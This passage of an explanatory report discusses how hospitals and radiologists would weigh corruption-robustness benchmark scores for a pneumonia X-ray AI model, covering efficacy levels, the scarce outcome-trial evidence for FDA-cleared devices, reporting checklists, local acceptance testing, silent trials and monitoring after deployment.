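Several features probably helped make the noise test acceptable. The noise is real, and adding it to an ECG imitates fairly well what happens on the patient, because the electrode picks up the heart's voltage and the interference together. Movement during an X-ray is different because it displaces the ribs and heart instead of laying something over them. The test also has a narrow purpose, and EC57 uses it alongside databases of unaltered recordings from many patients, so nobody has to infer from the noise test alone that the software recognises abnormal rhythms.

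The test has weaknesses that would count against a new medical benchmark. Its two ECGs represent only two patients, however many noisy copies are made from them, and the noise came from volunteers who were not ill. The data have also been public for decades, so developers can tune their software to them. These flaws are tolerable mainly because little depends on the test alone.

The same approach would suit some image faults, such as a thread or a speck of dirt on a tissue slide, because they lie over the tissue. Laboratories could cut many more artefacts out of real slides, as Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues did, record how much tissue each one covers, and report how many tumours a model misses at each level of coverage. Movement on X-rays can't be recorded separately from the patient, so developers would still need a simulator, and real blurred images to check it against.

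## How clinicians and hospitals would assess a corruption score

When a hospital is deciding whether to buy the pneumonia model, its radiologists want to know whether the model will help or harm their own patients when used on X-rays from their own bedside machines. A corruption score is measured on artificially damaged images from other patients, so it provides only a small part of the information they need.

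### Six levels of evidence

Radiologists had a scale for judging such evidence long before deep networks. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) describes six levels, from the technical quality of an image to the costs and benefits for society. Fryback and Thornbury designed the scale for scanners, but reviewers now use adapted versions for AI software.

| Level | Concerns | What the pneumonia model would need |
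|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical quality | Consistent output and few errors on the images it receives |
| 2 | Diagnostic accuracy | Good sensitivity and specificity on X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis |
| 3 | Diagnostic thinking | Radiologists who diagnose better with the model than without it |
| 4 | Treatment | Better decisions about antibiotics or further tests |
| 5 | Patient outcomes | Fewer deaths or complications, or a better quality of life |
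| 6 | Society | Enough benefit to justify the cost |

A MedMNIST-C score belongs at level 1 because it is a model's error rate on artificially damaged images, relative to AlexNet's. Sensitivity under simulated blur is closer to level 2, but only if the simulation affects the model much as real blur does. Similarly, Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, accept simulated trials in general as early evidence of accuracy, but note that the digital data must be realistic enough for the results to carry over to patients.

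According to Fryback and Thornbury, success at each level is necessary for success at the next but doesn't guarantee it. A model doesn't strictly need to do well under every corruption, though, since staff may retake badly blurred X-rays.

Gains also tend to shrink higher up the scale, from accuracy to treatment to patient outcomes. Suppose a more robust version of the model finds 6 more cases among 100 patients with pneumonia and a blurred X-ray. The radiologists would have found 4 of those anyway, and one of the other two patients is already taking the right antibiotic. The 6-point gain in sensitivity therefore changes the treatment of one patient in 100, who may or may not recover faster as a result.

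### How few devices have been tested on patient outcomes

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in PLOS Digital Health in August 2026, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for evidence from the upper levels for every AI device that FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They ran automated PubMed searches that combined device and manufacturer names with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also used a program to collect trial registration numbers from FDA's summary pages, then looked for papers linked to those numbers.

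Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5 percent) had a link to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure, and in three it was a process measure such as workflow efficiency. Only the remaining three measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function.

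These counts are probably too low. A manufacturer writes the summary for FDA before the device is cleared, so the summary can't include a trial that starts afterwards. Abulibdeh and colleagues could not read every summary in full, and they did not systematically search for unregistered studies. They describe all 34 as prospective trials, although their table classes four as retrospective. The study has no comparison group of devices that don't use AI, so it can't show that AI devices have less evidence than others.

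Other counts are higher but still low. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. It found some prospective data reported for 53 of them (7.7 percent) and a randomised trial reported for six. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found no clinical testing reported for 22.8 percent of the devices it covers.

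Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed the evidence published up to March 2023 for 173 radiology products on sale in Europe. They found evidence from level 3 or above for 31 percent of the products, evidence only from levels 1 and 2 for 35 percent, and no peer-reviewed papers for the other 34 percent. The 31 percent is much higher than the American 0.2 percent, in large part because the European review counts papers showing that radiologists changed their diagnoses, whereas the American figure includes only studies whose main outcome was the patient's health. Only 16 percent of the newer papers in the European review were prospective, and 45 percent were independent of the vendor.

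None of this shows that the untested devices are unsafe or ineffective, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) points out. But a hospital choosing between two pneumonia tools, neither with a trial, still needs some basis for its choice. A corruption score is cheap to produce and makes the tools easy to rank, so buyers may give it more weight than it deserves, even though the lack of a trial doesn't make a level 1 result any more informative about patients.

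Corruption tests have one advantage over trials, in that a developer can repeat them on every new version of the software. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that developers update software so quickly that the version in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. If the old version did well in a trial and the new one matches its score on the same corrupted images, the hospital has a little more reason to think that the trial's result still applies.

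Abulibdeh and colleagues want developers to test devices before clearance, first on diverse existing data and then in a prospective study of at least 500 patients. After clearance, they want an outcome trial of at least 2,000. A corruption test would fit easily into the work before clearance. The final trial may need to be much larger than 2,000. If a model lowers mortality from 10 percent to 9 percent, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Many hospitals will therefore have to decide whether to use a device years before such a trial is available.

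### What the guidelines ask about robustness

Hospitals can also check how fully a developer has reported its tests. CLAIM has the most direct mention of robustness of any reporting checklist. Its 2024 update, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues, 2024), has 44 items. One of them, "Robustness or sensitivity analysis", calls for an analysis of how the model responds "to various assumptions or initial conditions". A developer could satisfy that wording by retraining the model with five random seeds, without testing it on corrupted images.

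STARD-AI, the checklist that came out of the Delphi study mentioned earlier, is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a minimum set of criteria, with 18 items that are new or modified for AI. No item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* mentions robustness by name, but several would help a hospital interpret a corruption test.

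| What a hospital would want to know | CLAIM | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training augmentations | Types and ranges | Only as part of how the developer built the model |
| Machines and settings behind the images | Yes | Yes, with manufacturer and model |
| Images without a clear result | Number of examinations excluded | How the authors handled them |
| How much accuracy varies between conditions | Only under the broad robustness item | Any analyses of variability, and whether the authors planned them |
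| Statistical uncertainty | Yes | Yes |
| Who chose the corruptions, and why | No | No |

*FUTURE-AI* (2025), a BMJ guideline by 117 experts from 50 countries, comes closest to addressing clinical robustness. Robustness is one of its six principles, along with fairness, universality, traceability, usability and explainability. According to the summary in *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes*, developers should define the sources of variation in the data that could affect the tool, which is the first step in specifying robustness. Testing on outside data with different characteristics comes under universality, so a developer who follows FUTURE-AI could not substitute a blur test for testing at another hospital. But *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* notes that FUTURE-AI sets out broad principles rather than a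 list of what to report, so a paper may follow the guideline without including the figures a hospital needs.

Many studies fall well short of these guidelines. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* scored 325 studies against CLAIM, and on average the studies earned about half the available points for methods. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of dental AI, found that few studies reported robustness analyses and none had external validation.

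A paper's claim to have followed the CLAIM checklist does not prove that it did, either. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* describes a review of papers that made this claim, 59 percent of which included no evidence for it. When the reviewers checked the claims item by item, 81 percent were valid on average. A hospital should therefore look up the augmentations and confidence intervals itself rather than rely on a completed checklist.

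### Which evidence clinicians trust

No survey seems to have asked clinicians how much weight they would give a corruption score. The nearest evidence comes from interviews in *Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations*, a study of what helps or hinders the use of AI. Interviewees worried about whether a system would stay reliable as medical knowledge and patient populations change, and whether it would work outside the narrow setting its training data came from. The study calls this "data robustness" and considers it an influence on clinicians' confidence. None of these concerns is about blur or noise, so when a vendor calls a model robust because of its corruption score, a doctor may think the claim covers much more than the score measured.

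Radiologists' advice puts more weight on local and independent testing. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, notes that hospitals differ in patients, equipment and computer systems, which can affect how well a tool transfers. Antonissen and colleagues cite earlier warnings that regulatory approval doesn't guarantee clinical effectiveness and that independent evaluation is needed to reduce vendor bias. Boverhof and colleagues added a seventh level, local efficacy, to the efficacy scale because good evidence from elsewhere may not hold at a particular hospital.

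Abulibdeh and colleagues report that more than half of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, but that it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients. Its wide use was not good evidence that it worked. An image corruption test could not have revealed the problem either, because the model did not read images.

### Testing the model before using it

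Hospitals already have physicists run acceptance tests on new equipment to check that it meets its specification before staff use it on patients. The physicists repeat some of these checks for as long as the equipment is in service. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* recommends that hospitals learn from radiation oncology, where staff routinely manage complex equipment that can badly injure patients. Vendors should disclose how they deal with robustness, and hospitals should set up their own quality checks.

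For the pneumonia model, the hospital needs its own poor-quality X-rays from patients whose diagnosis it knows. Radiographers could tag X-rays as blurred, tilted or underexposed when they take them. Searching old reports for words such as "motion" is quicker, but it will probably find mostly the worst cases, because radiologists have little reason to mention slight blur.

The diagnosis used to score the model should come from something other than the blurred X-ray, such as a repeat image, a CT scan or the patient's later course. Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia, and the radiologists saw it in 90. The model finds 80 of those 90 and 3 of the 10 that the radiologists missed. If the hospital uses the radiologists' reports as the correct answers, the model's sensitivity appears to be 89 percent, but it is 83 percent.

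### How many blurred X-rays are enough?

Suppose the vendor predicts a sensitivity of 85 percent under blur, and the hospital wants to estimate the real figure to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence. The number of patients it needs is approximately

$$n=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{1.96^2\times0.85\times0.15}{0.05^2}\approx196,$$

where $p$ is the expected sensitivity, $d$ is the margin of error and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. All 196 must be different patients who have pneumonia and a blurred X-ray.

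Collecting enough blurred X-rays from patients with pneumonia takes a long time. If 5 percent of bedside X-rays are blurred and 20 percent of those patients have pneumonia, only one X-ray in 100 qualifies, so the hospital has to go through about 19,600 to find 196. At 50 a day, this takes 13 months. Three similar hospitals could do it together in a little over four months, but the result would be an average over their machines.

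Showing that a sensitivity is high enough is harder than estimating it. If the true sensitivity is 85 percent and the hospital requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 80 percent, it needs about 470 patients for an 80 percent chance of meeting that requirement.

A small hospital can detect a serious problem with only 50 patients, although the margin of about 10 points is too wide to confirm the vendor's figure. If the model finds only 30 of the 50 cases, the interval runs from about 46 to 72 percent, so the prediction of 85 percent was almost certainly wrong for this hospital.

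### Silent trials

Old images can't show how the model will fit into the hospital's current routine, so the next step is a silent trial, or shadow deployment, in which the staff treating the patients don't see the model's answers. The trial shows how often the model refuses an image, which faults reach it, and whether the hospital's software sends it images in the right format. It also assesses the model under real clinical conditions, which Balendran and colleagues find is usually missing.

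The model will sometimes detect a pneumonia that the radiologist missed, and keeping this hidden for months would be hard to justify. The hospital could record the original reading for the study and have another radiologist review the disagreements every day and contact the ward if a patient needs treatment.

The hospital can then compare the results with the benchmark's predictions, as in this invented example. The example includes archived cases because a silent trial alone would take too long to find enough cases.

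| Condition | Patients with pneumonia | Predicted sensitivity (%) | Observed sensitivity (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 200 | 92 | 91 | 86–94 |
| Blurred | 196 | 85 | 76 | 70–82 |
| Underexposed | 60 | 80 | 83 | 72–91 |
| Tilted | 40 | Not tested | 70 | 55–82 |

The model does about as well on clean X-rays as the vendor predicted, so the hospital's patients and machines probably don't make it less accurate in general. It does clearly worse than predicted on blurred X-rays. The simulated blur may have been too mild or too simple, or the patients who moved may have been sicker and harder to diagnose. To narrow this down, the hospital could add the benchmark's blur to its own clean X-rays, at a similar strength. If the model finds 85 percent of cases on those, the vendor's result applies to the hospital's patients, and either the real blur must differ from the simulated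 blur in an important way or the patients who moved must differ from the others.

The result for underexposure is consistent with the prediction, but 60 patients are too few to confirm it. The benchmark contained no tilted images, so the hospital would have learned about the model's low sensitivity on them only from its own test. The hospital might use the model only on straight, reasonably sharp X-rays, at least until the vendor improves it.

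A silent trial is still level 2 evidence, because nobody acts on the model's answers. Level 3 evidence would show whether radiologists make better decisions with the model. The hospital could collect it by comparing their diagnoses with and without the model, ideally choosing at random which X-rays are read with it.

### Monitoring after the model is in use

The model's performance can change after the hospital starts to rely on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a recent review, argues that oversight should cover how performance is distributed and maintained, not only whether the model passed a benchmark before release. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* applies FUTURE-AI to the daily work of sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. Their duties would include checking the quality of input images, logging the system's predictions alongside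 the clinical decisions, and auditing regularly for any decline in performance.

Hospitals can do some of this easily by tracking how often the model flags an X-ray, which doesn't require anyone to establish a diagnosis. Suppose the model normally flags 12 percent of 1,500 X-rays a month. Chance alone will almost always keep the monthly figure between 9.5 and 14.5 percent. If it jumps to 16 percent after the hospital buys a new portable machine, someone should investigate. The cause might be the machine or a bad month for influenza. Even if the figure stays steady, the model could be missing more cases, with extra false alarms making up the difference. The hospital therefore also needs to check a sample of X-rays against confirmed diagnoses periodically.

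Another inexpensive check is to keep the poor-quality X-rays from the acceptance test and rerun the model on them after every software update. This works like a corruption benchmark, except that the image flaws are real and come from the hospital's own machines. Because the patients are the same each time, even a small set can show that the new version misses cases the old one found. Staff should add recent images regularly, or the set will gradually stop matching what the machines produce.

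### What a usable score report would state

A vendor could save hospitals much of this work by publishing more than an average score. A hypothetical report on the pneumonia model might present its blur test like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and use | Version 3.1, which alerts radiologists to possible pneumonia on adults' bedside X-rays |
| Perturbation | Simulated patient movement, blurring the image by 0.5 to 2 mm |
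| Who chose it | Four radiographers and two radiologists, after measuring the blur on bedside X-rays at three hospitals |
| Test patients | 200 with pneumonia and 400 without, from two hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Clean X-rays | Sensitivity 91% (interval 86–94), specificity 90% (87–93) |
| Same X-rays with blur | Sensitivity 85% (79–89), specificity 88% (84–91) |
| Refusals | 3% of the blurred X-rays, all counted as errors |
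| Training augmentations | Blur of up to 1 mm on 20% of the training images |
| Real blurred X-rays | 60 other patients with pneumonia, sensitivity 80% (68–88) |

From this report, a radiologist can see that simulated blur causes the model to miss about six more of every 100 patients with pneumonia. The model's training covered blur of only up to 1 mm, so the vendor should give separate results for blur of 1 to 2 mm. The real cases are the most relevant to a hospital, but there are only 60 patients, so their results fit both the simulated sensitivity of 85 percent and a sensitivity below 70 percent.
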